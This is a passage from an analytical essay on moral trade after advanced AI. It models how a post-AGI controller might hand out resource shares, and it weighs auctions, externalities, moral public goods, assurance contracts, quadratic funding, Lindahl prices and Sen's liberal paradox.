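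Nardo nevertheless puts the chance of a stratified future at about 5 percent, the product of four rough guesses. These are 75 percent that resources go to the values that care about them most, 50 percent that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when people divide the resources, 45 percent that the two still want different things by then, and 30 percent that the division lasts. The first guess, which concerns efficient exchange, is the highest, and most of Nardo's doubt is about who takes part and how their values change.

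One reader objected that some people's utopias are intolerable to others. One person may see wild nature as full of suffering, while another would find life in a fully AI-managed environment a kind of torture. Nardo replied that people who feel the first way usually care about suffering everywhere, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. Nardo had no good answer for a person who cares only whether any suffering exists on Earth, and raised holy sites that two religions both want as another hard case. Shares and prices can settle who gets such a site, but the other side will still mourn its loss.

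Differences in patience are another source of gains. Suppose one group halves the value of a resource for each century of delay. It would give up a thousand units usable in a thousand years for one unit usable now, and a group that does not mind waiting would accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that patient people tend to gain resources anyway because they save more, but that this takes a long time and someone may make the important decisions first. Trade could give patient groups control of distant-future resources much faster.

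Risk-averse people can trade with people who aren't, or pool their risks. In a case from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, two great powers each have an even chance of controlling 10,000 units of resources or ending up with 1. If each power values every tenfold increase equally, this gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. A treaty that split the resources evenly would give each power 5,000. Once one controller is dominant, it is too late for this bargain, though the controller's gifts may spread resources much as the treaty would have.

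Other uncertainties would remain, such as whether there are moral facts. In another example from Forethought, Ava is strongly motivated to do good if moral facts exist, while Ben is equally motivated either way. They agree that Ben will pay Ava if extensive reflection by AI systems finds that moral realism is roughly right, and that Ava will pay Ben if it does not. Each then has more resources in the scenario where those resources matter more to them. Ava and Ben have to agree before they know the answer, which is a reason for a controller to hand out shares early.

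Parties can also gain by ceasing to work against each other. Ord describes Rebecca, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher, who plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Both would rather have $2,000 go to Oxfam than have their gifts cancel out, so they redirect the money there. The trade can still work if they disagree about some of the facts. If each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other, each values the two opposing gifts at a net $500 to their own cause, and will agree to the trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to that cause. If Christopher were planning to give $10,000, each could redirect $1,000 and he would give his other $9,000 as before.

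All of this assumes that people will trade one concern for another. Tomasik warns that offering money for a sacred value seems to make people less willing to compromise, although they are more willing to give up one sacred value for another. An auction in a single currency might therefore miss bargains that the same people would make by barter.

### Hybrid goods and the hard case

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a use of resources that serves two views at once a *hybrid good*, such as a society of very blissful and very wise people. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, the owner of one galaxy cares about pleasure and the owner of another cares about freedom. The first could make their society much freer while giving up little pleasure, and the second could make theirs more pleasant while giving up little freedom. Each owner would then get something they value from both galaxies.

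Suppose n views value resources linearly and hold equal shares, so each would get 1/n of its maximum possible value by using its share alone. Suppose also that some hybrid good scores h on every view, where 1 is the best use of the resources by that view's standard. If all the resources go to the hybrid, each view gets h, which is n × h times what it would get alone. With two views and a hybrid that scores 0.7, each goes from 0.5 to 0.7, a gain of 40 percent. If the hybrid scored 0.4, both would do worse than they would alone, so there would be no deal.

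Two views can therefore at most double their value, even with a hybrid that is nearly perfect for both. Forethought points out that a hundredfold gain from a hybrid would take a single good that was nearly optimal for a hundred different views, and doubts that one would usually exist. (Many owners could gain more by jointly funding something they all value slightly, if they can agree to pay for it.)

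There is also little reason to expect h to be high. Someone with a linear view and advanced technology would look for the arrangement of matter that yields the most value per unit. That arrangement is probably very specific, so moving a short way toward someone else's ideal could lose most of the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect a "narcissism of small differences", in which people with views as close as Annie's and Bob's gain least from each other. Annie and Claudia, the environmentalist, might both be pleased with a monastery in an untouched forest. By the same reasoning, two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best may have less to offer each other than either has to offer someone who only wants a nice life on Earth.

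A reader of Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* remarked that many competing longtermist values would divide the utopia's outer region between them. The division between near and far would still produce a large gain, but the holders of exotic values might then find little to trade with each other.

Some owners would prefer a chance at everything to a guaranteed share. Tomasik describes an agent for whom the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. To this agent, half of all matter M is worth M²/4, but an even chance of getting all of it is worth M²/2. Two such agents with equal endowments would double their expected value by tossing a coin for everything. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. If they are common, free exchange would recover the gains by concentrating nearly all resources among a few owners again.

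Goldstein and Salib reject the pessimism about linear views because they think it wrongly treats the amount of resources as fixed. They argue that specialisation and innovation can increase it even without agreement about ends. One civilisation could study propulsion while another studies how to turn matter into computers. Both would benefit from finishing sooner, since every year of delay puts more of the universe beyond reach. Civilisations at very different technological levels could still trade, because each would have a comparative advantage in something. Even after every galaxy has an owner, better technology could get more out of each one.

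Goldstein and Salib are right that Annie and Bob have something to trade, but the size of the gain depends on how many resources the research takes. Suppose each controls 50 galaxies and would have to use 2 galaxies' worth of resources to develop both technologies alone. If they divide the work, each uses 1 and keeps 49 instead of 48, a gain of about 2 percent, plus whatever they gain by expanding sooner. The gain would be much larger only if large parts of the technology took too many resources for either to develop alone. The gains would also end when the discoveries did, although Goldstein and Salib cite an argument by Nielsen that finding the basic laws of a field may be only the start of innovation in it, as it was in computer science.

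Specialisation also barely changes how resources are split between rival views. Annie and Bob both end up with slightly more, and Bob still uses his half for something Annie thinks worthless. By Ord's definition this is not moral trade. The future gets better according to both views, but not much closer to the best future either could have.

### Results by type of moral view

People who hold a moral view can gain enormously from trade and still end up with little of what they value. If they start with a millionth of all resources and trade their way up to a thousandth, they have gained a thousandfold but still lack 99.9 percent of what they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore ask how good the world would be after trade according to the correct moral view, whatever that is. They call a future *mostly great* if it achieves most of the value that was possible.

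Their answer depends on the structure of the correct view. A view is *bounded above* if, on that view, there is a limit to how good the world can be. Satiable views are bounded above, and linear views are not. A bounded view may combine goods and bads before applying the limit, so that a bad can cancel a good, or it may total them separately, with each total approaching its own limit. On some views, bads also weigh much more heavily than goods. These differences matter because threats, if people carry them out, would fill part of the universe with things that somebody thinks are terrible.

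| Correct view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, goods and bads added jointly, bads not much heavier | Mostly great future likely | Mostly great future within reach |
| Bounded above, added jointly, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Within reach |
| Bounded above, goods and bads added separately | Unlikely, and the total may be zero or negative | Within reach |
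| Linear, bads not much heavier | Uncertain, and depends on finding good hybrids | Trade probably not enough |
| Linear, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Trade probably not enough |

A controller could do a great deal of good for the bounded views with few resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend giving at least a small fraction of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, since this could bring many of them close to their best future. Equal shares would do this without requiring the controller to identify those views.

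For the linear views, the result depends mainly on how much of the universe their holders own before and after trade. Such values are uncommon today, and the people who hold them are unusually altruistic. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect great wealth to bring out people's insatiable preferences, which need not be altruistic. Someone might want endless copies of themselves, galaxies as collector's items, or more shrines than a rival has. Extreme wealth does not seem to turn most people into philanthropists. Billionaires today have about $16 trillion, which would yield some $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away around $50 billion a year.

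### A model of rare holders

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates how many people need to hold power for the correct view to do well, assuming that view is linear. The model has three kinds of powerholder. *Bodhisattvas* want to fill the universe with diverse flourishing societies, which the model takes to be the correct goal. *Rivals* also want as much of the universe as possible, but for an incompatible goal. *Easygoers* want a good life for humanity in the Milky Way and care little about the rest.

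After the intelligence explosion, an auction allocates the resources of space. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and the galaxies near it. The distant galaxies stay cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals split them. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, and the two groups have the same average wealth, the bodhisattvas get B/(R + B) of the distant galaxies. Since nearly all resources are in the distant galaxies, this is roughly the fraction of possible value that the future achieves.

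Suppose there are N powerholders, drawn at random from humanity, and each has probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival. If any bodhisattvas or rivals turn up at all, the bodhisattvas' average share is p/(p + q). The chance that at least one turns up is 1 − (1 − p − q)^N. The expected value of the future is the product of the two:

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

For small N this grows almost in proportion to N, because each added powerholder is another chance to include a bodhisattva. Once N is large enough that some bodhisattvas are almost certain to be present, adding people increases the expected numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals in the same proportion. The average therefore stays at p/(p + q), and the result only becomes less variable.

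Forethought illustrates this with p and q both equal to 1 in 10,000, and the table uses the same values. Forethought also considers *destroyers*, people who would wreck everything if they could, so that a single one reduces the value of the future to zero. The table's last column adds them at a rate of one in a million, the middle of the range Forethought offers as a wild guess.

| Powerholders | Expected share of possible value | With destroyers at one in a million |
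|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

The increase comes entirely from trade. If people could not sell their equal shares, bodhisattvas would control an average of 0.01 percent no matter how many powerholders there were. Free exchange lets them buy what the easygoers don't want, which raises their share from 0.01 percent to half.

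With these rates the benefit levels off soon after 10,000 powerholders, but nobody knows the true rates. Forethought estimates p by multiplying three guesses. Between 0.1 and 50 percent of people are committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing the most good, 10 to 50 percent of those would reflect in the right way, and 1 to 100 percent of those start from the right intuitions. The product ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. If bodhisattvas and rivals are each one in a million, 10,000 powerholders would achieve only 1 percent of the possible value on average, and the benefit would keep growing up to a million powerholders or more. Averaged over the whole range, each tenfold increase in powerholders adds roughly the same benefit until about 10^5 or 10^6.

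Forethought's overall range of 10^4 to 10^6 powerholders also takes into account that some people might direct AI systems to examine every known value system for insights that others would accept. A group of 10,000 would probably include at least one such person. The chance of jointly funding widely shared goals keeps improving up to about a million people. Adding destroyers to the model lowers the best number to about 10,000 on Forethought's guesses, but Forethought gives them less weight because it thinks one person probably could not destroy so much alone. It says that the figures are very sensitive to its guesses, and that the true optimum is probably higher because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who seize it.

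The guess about rivals seems to matter most and has the least support. Forethought assumes that rivals are about as rare as bodhisattvas because both need an unusual interest in distant galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill instead make the rough guess that if 1 person in N has the relevant altruistic values, such people make up about 10 in N of everyone whose values are roughly linear. With 1 bodhisattva in 10,000 people, about one person in ten would then have roughly linear values, and nearly all of these would be rivals. The bodhisattvas would get 0.1 percent of the distant galaxies, one five-hundredth of what they get in the table. The average would level off after about ten powerholders, though with so few it would consist of a very small chance of a good future and a very large chance of nothing.

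### Choosing recipients without knowing their values

A controller who hands out endowments decides who the powerholders are. The first welfare theorem guarantees efficiency only among the people who trade, so it doesn't correct a bad choice of recipients. If none of the recipients is a bodhisattva, the easygoers will sell the distant galaxies to the rivals, and the result will be Pareto efficient for everyone who received a share but worth almost nothing on the correct moral view.

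The controller can easily make this mistake if it doesn't know people's values, and it is likely to if it includes only a small group. If bodhisattvas are one in 10,000 and the controller picks 1,000 people at random, there is about a 90 percent chance that it will miss them all. With 10,000 people the chance is 37 percent, and with 100,000 it is about 1 in 22,000. The controller can reduce this risk without knowing anyone's values by choosing more people at random or by including everyone.

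The number of recipients is a poor measure of the gains if the recipients resemble one another. Forethought assumes that powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen living humans, and calls this a major limitation, since people who seize power together usually share a background. If a controller gave shares to 100,000 employees of its own company, or members of its own party, their values might vary much less than those of 100,000 people drawn at random from the world's population. Loyal recipients would also be worse at arguing with the controller. Forethought thinks that a ruler surrounded by yes-men gains a lot from even ten or a hundred independent equals, provided that they talk to each other.

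Moorhouse and MacAskill note that if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, and improving it is cheap, a minority who do care could pay the rest to treat these minds better. Unless the controller gives digital minds a share of their own, they will have nothing to trade with, and their treatment will depend on whether that minority received a share.

The gains also depend on how much the controller keeps, because each group's share of the distant galaxies in the auction depends on how much it can spend. Suppose the controller has linear values, keeps 99 percent of everything, and divides the remaining 1 percent equally among 100,000 people, ten of whom are bodhisattvas and ten of whom are rivals. The bodhisattvas would hold a millionth of all resources. If the controller bids in the same auction, the easygoers will sell it most of their distant holdings in exchange for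 places near home, and the bodhisattvas will end up with about a millionth of the distant galaxies. If the controller promises not to bid, the bodhisattvas and rivals will split the 1 percent, leaving the bodhisattvas with about half a percent, 5,000 times as much. A controller that kept bidding could not match that even by giving away ten times as many resources.

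## When people care what others do with their shares

The bodhisattvas in that auction want flourishing societies to exist, and it should not matter to them who owns the galaxies those societies are in. If a rival had a change of heart and built one, the bodhisattvas would gain without buying anything. The welfare theorems exclude such gains because they assume that each person cares only about their own final bundle. Nearly everyone with a moral view cares about more than that. Victoria, the vegetarian in Ord's story, cares about the animals Paul eats, which are not part of her bundle.

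### How a moral view creates an externality

In the textbook example of an externality, smoke from a factory dirties the neighbours' washing, and the factory owner has no reason to take this into account. Moral views can create externalities without any physical effect on the person who objects. Suppose Victoria and Paul each receive a galaxy, and Paul fills his with factory farms. Victoria's galaxy is unchanged, but the world is now much worse by her standards, and the prices Paul faced did not reflect this.

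Goldstein and Salib expect easier bargaining to deal with many externalities, and they add that externalities almost never spread far. A careless driver, for example, endangers people on nearby roads, however many people live elsewhere. This is persuasive for cars and smoke, but moral concern need not weaken with distance. Someone who objects to suffering objects to it even a billion light years away, so one owner's choices can matter to every other owner.

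Li, Zenou and Zhou (2026), in *When Do Markets Work?*, use a two-person economy to show how trade goes wrong in such cases. As an illustration, suppose Nora and Sam each start with one unit of ore and one of forest. Sam cares only about his own ore and forest. Nora also cares about Sam's forest, and values each unit of it 0.7 times as much as a unit of her own. Each person's score is their ore multiplied by the forest that counts for them, so at the start Nora's score is 1 × (1 + 0.7) = 1.7 and Sam's is 1 × 1 = 1.

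At the market price, Nora sells some forest for ore. She ends with 1.15 ore and 0.79 forest, and Sam ends with 0.85 ore and 1.21 forest, so their scores rise to 1.88 and 1.03. If Nora then gave Sam another 0.2 of forest for 0.08 of ore, the scores would rise to 1.94 and 1.09. Nora doesn't offer this at market prices because she assumes her sales don't change how much forest Sam has. She therefore counts each unit she sells as a complete loss, although she would still enjoy 0.7 of it in Sam's hands. Two people could find the better deal by talking, but thousands of Noras and Sams trading at posted prices would have no reason to look for it.

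The market outcome would be efficient if Sam cared about Nora's forest exactly as she cares about his, because moving forest from one to the other would then bring no benefit that the market misses. More generally, Li and her co-authors prove for their basic model that a market with externalities is efficient if and only if each person's influence on others, relative to everyone else's, is the same for every good. Moral views are rarely so symmetrical. For example, Victoria objects to Paul's meat, but he doesn't object to her vegetables.

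The losses can still be small. In one of their examples, with three people and three goods, 97.5 percent of the resources would have been enough to make everyone as well off as they were under the market. But that model fixes the amount of each good. Owners of galaxies also decide what to make, and the losses can then be far larger.

### What survives of the two theorems

Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, asked which parts of the standard theory hold when people care about each other. A person's preferences are separable if how they rank bundles of goods for their own use does not depend on what other people have. Generous or envious people can have separable preferences. The paper proves that people with separable preferences who always prefer more for themselves buy exactly what selfish people would buy, so prices and holdings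 are the same as in a selfish economy.

This weakens Hayek's argument that prices carry scattered knowledge. When A trades with B, the price reflects how much A wants to live near the Sun, but not what A thinks of B's plans. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) similarly finds that people who care about how society distributes things still make self-centred choices, though they might give up some of their own prosperity for a better distribution if they were the social planner. A controller that studied every trade would miss these preferences. Public goods are an exception, because *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?* (Heidhues and Riedel, 2007) finds that social preferences change demand and market outcomes once such goods exist.

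When people care about what others consume, the first welfare theorem generally fails, even if they are kind. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe two people who each have one unit of a good and a third, selfish person who has none. The first two each value a unit of their own at 1 and a unit the third person has at 2/3. Neither gives anything away, since the giver would lose 1 and gain only 2/3. If both gave, each would lose 1 and gain 4/3, and the third person would have 2 units. All three would be better off, but this requires a binding agreement between the two givers.

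The second theorem does better, since it still holds if people care about one another's well-being and any additional resources could be shared out so that everyone gains. Dufwenberg and his co-authors show why the sharing condition is needed with a "hateful society" of two people, each of whom minds the other's well-being twice as much as they enjoy their own. Destroying everything is then Pareto efficient, because any change that helped one person would hurt the other. No market would produce that outcome, since both people would consume what they own.

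The important restriction for moral trade is that, in this version of the theorem, people may care about others only through those others' well-being, as they judge it themselves and whatever its source. If Victoria cared about Paul in this way, a steak that pleased him would please her too. She objects to the steak itself, so the theorem does not cover her.

*Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) makes the same distinction. Suppose one person's welfare is u₁ = f(x) + a·u₂ and another's is u₂ = g(y) + b·u₁, where x and y are their own actions. As long as ab is below 1, so that love or spite does not escalate without limit, the outcome is efficient when each person does what is best for themselves. Inefficiency arises when people care directly about each other's actions, or when everyone draws on the same limited stock. Both conditions hold for galaxy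 owners who have moral views about each other's galaxies.

Some people care more about what others could have chosen than about what they did choose. They may want every family to be able to afford child care, whether or not the family uses it. Dufwenberg and his co-authors show that a market outcome is then efficient at the prevailing prices only if every redistribution of income would leave somebody worse off. This condition fails when there are many rich altruists, because a small transfer from each of them to a poor person can make everybody better off. A controller that handed out equal shares would already have made those transfers, which counts in favour of its scheme.

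### Arrow's missing markets

Kenneth Arrow, who helped prove the welfare theorems, also showed how to rescue them on paper. Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, proposed treating each externality as a commodity with its own price. Suppose there are n people and m goods, and person i uses some of good k. Arrow regards i as a producer who turns each unit of k into n products, one for each person whom i's use affects, including i. In place of m commodities there are now n²m. If each had a market, the usual theorems would apply again. For efficiency, the prices that different people pay for i's use of a unit must add up to the price of the unit itself:

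P₁ᵢₖ + P₂ᵢₖ + … + Pₙᵢₖ = qₖ.

Here Pⱼᵢₖ is what person j pays for each unit of good k that i uses, and qₖ is the ordinary price of k. People who dislike the use have a negative price, so they receive compensation. According to Berta (2016), general equilibrium theory's definition of an externality as a kind of missing market comes from this paper.

Arrow saw that creating the markets would not be enough, because each of the new commodities "has precisely one buyer and one seller". Only Paul can sell his abstinence to Victoria, and only Victoria can buy her share of it. Competition cannot set a price, so they must bargain, and bargaining can fail even when both sides would gain. Arrow's example is a developer who needs many small parcels of land. The owner of any essential parcel can demand the whole profit, so the project may never happen. A million owners with one kind of use each would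 need a trillion of these markets. Superintelligent delegates might manage that many, but each market would still have only two traders.

The other obstacle is excluding people who don't pay. A lighthouse keeper can turn off the light when a ship that hasn't paid comes into range, but a person who is glad that a happy civilisation exists benefits whether or not they pay for it.

### A million owners and one shared good

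A *moral public good* is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, regardless of who pays for it. The term comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Forethought traces the idea to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that he was distressed by poverty and "benefited equally whether I or someone else pays for its alleviation".

Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. An owner can fill it with simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each owner values copies a thousand times as much as the shared good, and values both linearly. Let xᵢ be the resources owner i spends on copies, g the total that everyone spends on the shared good, and m the relative value of the shared good, here 1/1,000. Then owner i's utility is

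uᵢ = xᵢ + m·g.

An owner who moves one galaxy from copies to the shared good loses 1 and gains m, a terrible deal. If k owners do it together, each still loses 1 but gains k·m, because each benefits from all k contributions. The agreement is worthwhile only if

k·m ≥ 1,

and it makes its members strictly better off only above that point. Two owners would each give up 1 for a return of 0.002. No pair can gain, and neither can any group smaller than a thousand. If all million take part, each gets 1,000 where copies alone would have given 1.

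Each owner still prefers to stay out. If the other 999,999 contribute, an owner who joins them gets a value of 1,000, while one who keeps a galaxy of copies gets about 1,001. This is the free-rider problem. Ordinary exchange doesn't solve it, because all owners have identical resources and no two of them can do better by making a deal. The market is therefore in equilibrium with nobody contributing, at a thousandth of the value that was possible.

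The condition extends to owners who value the shared good differently. An owner i who contributes gᵢ accepts the deal only if gᵢ ≤ mᵢ·g. Summing over contributors gives g ≤ g·Σmᵢ, so their relative values must sum to at least 1. People who care a lot can make up for people who care very little, but only by contributing more, which requires someone to know who they are.

Forethought's fuller model has 10 billion people and $100 trillion. People also want basic goods such as food and shelter, whose value levels off as they get more. They value copies 5 billion times as much as the shared good.

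| Who decides | Basic goods | Copies of owners | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, no agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, full agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Handing out shares does nothing for the shared good unless the owners can also act together, and it can make matters worse. In another of Forethought's cases, people gain nothing from having more than a fixed amount for themselves. Suppose that amount is 1 unit and the world has 10 million units. A single owner would spend 1 unit on personal wants and the other 9,999,999 on the shared good. A million owners would each take a unit for themselves, leaving 9 million for the shared good. This assumes that the single owner values the shared good, unlike a controller who wants monuments to itself.

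Having more recipients helps here because each person has to give up less to fund the shared good, whereas in the auction it helped by raising the chance of including someone with the right values. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people will value their private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be in the billions. If a controller gave shares to 10,000 people, those people could fund the shared good at a ratio of a few thousand, but not at a ratio of a million.

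Two features of real preferences could shrink the thousandfold gain. People today seem to spend a roughly fixed fraction of their income on good causes, and rarely give much more after learning that a charity is far more effective than they thought. Forethought points out that such people would not respond to the discount that cooperation offers. Preferences can also be partly shared. Suppose a nationalist values copies at 1, the good of the nation at 0.01 and the good of everyone at 0.0001. With a billion fellow nationalists in a population of 10 billion, a joint fund for the nation returns 10 million per unit contributed and a universal fund returns only 1 million, so the nationalists would do better to fund the nation.

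### Contracts that depend on other people signing

An owner who fears being the only one to contribute could sign a contract that takes effect only if enough others sign. If the contract needs every signature, nobody can benefit from it without contributing, but a single owner who is stubborn, or whose values the drafter misjudged, can block it. A contract that needs only 90 percent of signatures can survive some refusals, so an owner who expects it to pass anyway would rather not sign.

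Forethought models this choice with N owners who decide simultaneously. Each signer pays $1 if at least a fraction q of the owners sign. If the contract passes, a signer's net gain is mqN − 1 and a non-signer's is mqN. Signers can gain only if mqN is greater than 1, the same condition as before. Even then, there is no equilibrium in which everybody signs, and there is one in which nobody does. Forethought therefore looks at the equilibrium in which each owner signs with the same probability. At that probability, the expected gain from being the decisive signer equals the expected loss from paying $1 when the contract would have passed anyway. With 1,000 owners who value the shared good at 1 percent of copies, and a 90 percent threshold, the contract passes about a third of the time.

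A larger population makes the contract more likely to pass, but the odds improve more slowly than the gains grow, because each owner's chance of being decisive falls roughly as 1/√N. Passing therefore requires m√N to be reasonably large, while mutual benefit requires only that mN be reasonably large. If m is 1/1,000, a 90 percent contract could benefit its signers once there are about 1,100 owners, but in the same model it does not have an even chance of passing until there are around 175,000. The million galaxy owners would succeed about 80 percent of the time, which is better than Forethought's general pessimism suggests. That pessimism does fit other cases, such as 100 million people who value the shared good at a hundred-thousandth of copies. Their contract would almost never pass, although each signer would get $900 of value for $1.

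Variations on the contract don't remove the difficulty. A *dominant assurance contract* pays signers a small sum if the deal fails, which makes signing safer, but owners are still tempted not to sign because the deal might succeed without them. Forethought also cites Saijo and Yamato's 2010 proof that, within certain classes of one-shot schemes, no voluntary scheme can guarantee that everyone contributes to a good from which nobody can be excluded. Schemes with several rounds, where owners can see who has contributed so far, might do better, but Forethought has spent less time on those.

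The unanimous contract might work if its drafter could perfectly predict what people will sign. The drafter could then list exactly the owners who would benefit, and each would know that the deal fails if they refuse. But people who expected this could alter their own minds beforehand so that they no longer cared about the shared good. The drafter would leave them off the list, and the others would have to provide the good without their help. The drafter could prevent this by committing to include everyone who had ever cared, but that would require a reliable history of every owner's values, and the attraction of handing out shares was that nobody would need to compile such a history.

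### Taxes and matching funds

Forethought's preferred remedy is a government that can tax people to fund the shared goods they vote for. The million owners would all vote for such a tax, since each would give up 1 and get 1,000 in return. Goldstein and Salib give another reason for optimism about democracy, drawn from *selectorate theory*, a model of how leaders stay in power. A leader who needs the support of a few generals can buy it with private favours, but one who needs the support of half the population finds it cheaper to provide public goods. Goldstein and Salib see no reason for this to change in the far future.

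The theory explains roads and schools better than it explains happy civilisations in galaxies no voter will visit, although leaders would have the same incentive to provide those if voters rewarded them for it. Disagreement among owners is a harder problem. Suppose 600,000 of the million owners value the shared good and 400,000 don't. The majority could tax everyone's whole galaxy, raising its own members' payoffs from 1 to 1,000 and cutting the minority's from 1 to 0. The result is Pareto efficient, but it isn't a trade, and if the majority can impose it, the minority's endowments were never secure. A controller that wanted to exempt the minority would have to find out who belonged to it, and every owner would have a reason to claim they did.

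Forethought also considers *quadratic funding*, in which a sponsor tops up small donations. The total a cause receives is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If a million people give 1 cent each, the cause gets $10 billion, of which the donors paid $10,000. Forethought objects that the matching money must come from outside, and doubts there would be a source without taxes.

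A dominant controller is such a source, at least before it has handed everything out. It could keep, say, half of all resources as a matching fund. Nearly all the money for shared goods would then come from the fund, and people's tiny donations would act mainly as votes on how to spend it. The controller would not need to know anyone's values in advance. It would have to stop people from swapping donations to each other's pet projects, because the formula rewards such swaps too, and the resources in the fund would not be available for ordinary trade. Even so, the fund looks like one of the more promising additions to the endowment scheme, and free exchange alone would not produce it.

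### Personal prices and truthful reports

Arrow's equation suggests charging each person a different price for the same shared good. In a *Lindahl equilibrium*, everyone's personal prices add up to the cost of the good, and at those prices everyone wants the same amount of it. Li and her co-authors show that this restores efficiency in their model. Some people may still object, because they now have to pay for an externality they used to enjoy for free.

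With Lindahl prices, Sam holds both units of forest, Nora pays half the price of each, and they each have one unit of ore. Sam's score rises from 1.03 to 2, but Nora's falls from 1.88 to 1.4, below the 1.7 she had before any trade. She would do better to refuse, so Lindahl prices would have to be compulsory.

Setting Lindahl prices also requires knowing what people value. If half of the million galaxy owners did not care about the shared good, their Lindahl price would be zero and each of the others would pay 1/500,000 of the cost. An owner who cared but pretended not to would keep a whole galaxy and lose only a thousandth of a galaxy in value. Market competition would not reveal the lie, because each personal price has only one buyer.

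In the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves described mechanisms in which each participant does best by reporting their true values. Suppose three owners are considering a project that would cost them 30 each and is worth 60, 35 and 10 to them. Their net gains are 30, 5 and −20. The sum is positive, so the project goes ahead. Each owner then pays a surcharge equal to the loss their own report has imposed on the others. Without the first owner, the total would be −15 and the project would not go ahead, so that owner pays 15 and still gains 15 overall. The other two owners' reports did not change the outcome, so they pay no surcharge.

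No owner gains by lying. If the first owner reported less than 45, the project would fail and the gain of 15 would be lost, while reporting more would change nothing. The third owner could stop the project with a low enough report, but would then owe a surcharge of 35 to avoid a loss of 20.

Someone outside the group has to receive the surcharge, because returning it to the owners could give them a reason to misreport their values. A dominant controller could fill that role better than most governments. But the third owner loses 20 and would never join voluntarily. The mechanism also fails if people collude. If the first two owners both claimed a value of 1,000, neither would be decisive, so neither would pay the surcharge. The controller would also have to collect a number from everyone for each project, in a currency worth the same to all of them. It would therefore learn a good deal about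 people's values, though none of this has to happen before it makes the gifts.

Forethought hopes that *evidential cooperation in large worlds* could prevent free-riding without a central body. If the universe contains vast numbers of agents who reason much as you do, your decision to fund a shared good or to free-ride is evidence that they will do the same, so free-riding makes no sense. The argument requires an unusual theory of rational choice and confidence that distant agents resemble you. If it is sound, it would also give a single ruler the same enormous return on funding shared goods, which weakens the case for spreading resources to fund them.

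### Uses that others find abhorrent

If people may use their shares freely, some may do things that others consider monstrous. Suppose one owner wants to fill a galaxy with creatures bred to suffer, and each of a million others minds this a thousandth as much as that owner enjoys it. Their total objection is a thousand times the owner's enjoyment. If they split the payment evenly, buying the owner out would cost each of them about a millionth of what the owner stands to gain. But preventing the suffering is another moral public good. A thousand contributors are just enough to make the payment worthwhile, and each would prefer that the others pay. Payments would also reward people who planned an atrocity in order to be bought off.

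The controller could instead give objectors a veto. By the Coase theorem, this would only change who pays whom if bargaining were frictionless. But if a million people each held a veto, each would be like the owner of one of Arrow's essential parcels, able to hold out for a larger payment. Since somebody objects to nearly everything, owners might be able to do very little with their galaxies.

Taxing objectionable uses in proportion to the harm they do would avoid both problems if anyone could measure the harm. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make externalities much easier to quantify. That seems likely for pollution, where instruments can detect the harm. But with moral objections, the harm is the objection itself, and people who want their neighbours taxed heavily have an incentive to exaggerate it.

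If people spend money to support a law against someone else's private conduct, Arrow observed, a strict economist must conclude that the conduct affects their utility. His examples were homosexuality and drug-taking, "crimes without victims" under the criminal law of his time. He asked whether externalities should include everything anyone cares about, or whether, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, some preferences about other people's lives are not a legitimate basis for policy. Arrow saw that economics can't settle this question, and he left it open.

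The controller has to decide which objections to other people's use of their shares count, because the terms of the shares will settle the question either way. If every objection counts, a minority's way of life depends on whether it can outbid a majority that finds it disgusting. If only objections on behalf of victims count, someone must decide who is a victim, and people will disagree most sharply about the cases that matter most, such as whether a simulated creature can suffer. A ban on torture written into every share would probably have very wide support and may well be the right choice, but it would still be the controller's moral judgement rather than a result of free exchange.

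### Prude and Lewd

The economist Amartya Sen gave this conflict its classic form in 1970, when he proved that even a minimal respect for personal liberty can clash with the Pareto principle. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes, and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than expose Lewd to its influence. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, believing it would do Prude good, but would rather read it than have nobody read it.

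Respect for liberty seems to mean that each person may decide whether to read a book. Prude would rather not read it, so nobody reading beats Prude reading. Lewd would rather read it, so Lewd reading beats nobody reading. But both of them prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading. Each option loses to another, so no choice respects both liberty and the preference they share.

If Prude and Lewd treat their liberties as endowments, they can trade them. Without a trade, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. Both would prefer the reverse, so Prude could agree to read it in return for Lewd's promise not to. This has the same structure as Victoria's bargain with Paul. In both cases, each person gives up control over a private choice to influence the other's, and each thinks the world is better for it.

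Sen doubted that such a contract resolves the paradox. Enforcing it would mean checking what people read in private, which seems at odds with protecting liberty. He also thought that Prude and Lewd might decline to make it, because a person can wish that someone else read differently and still believe that this wish doesn't justify interfering. On that view, some moral trades don't happen because people have scruples about making them, so a controller who found few such trades should not conclude that the market had failed.

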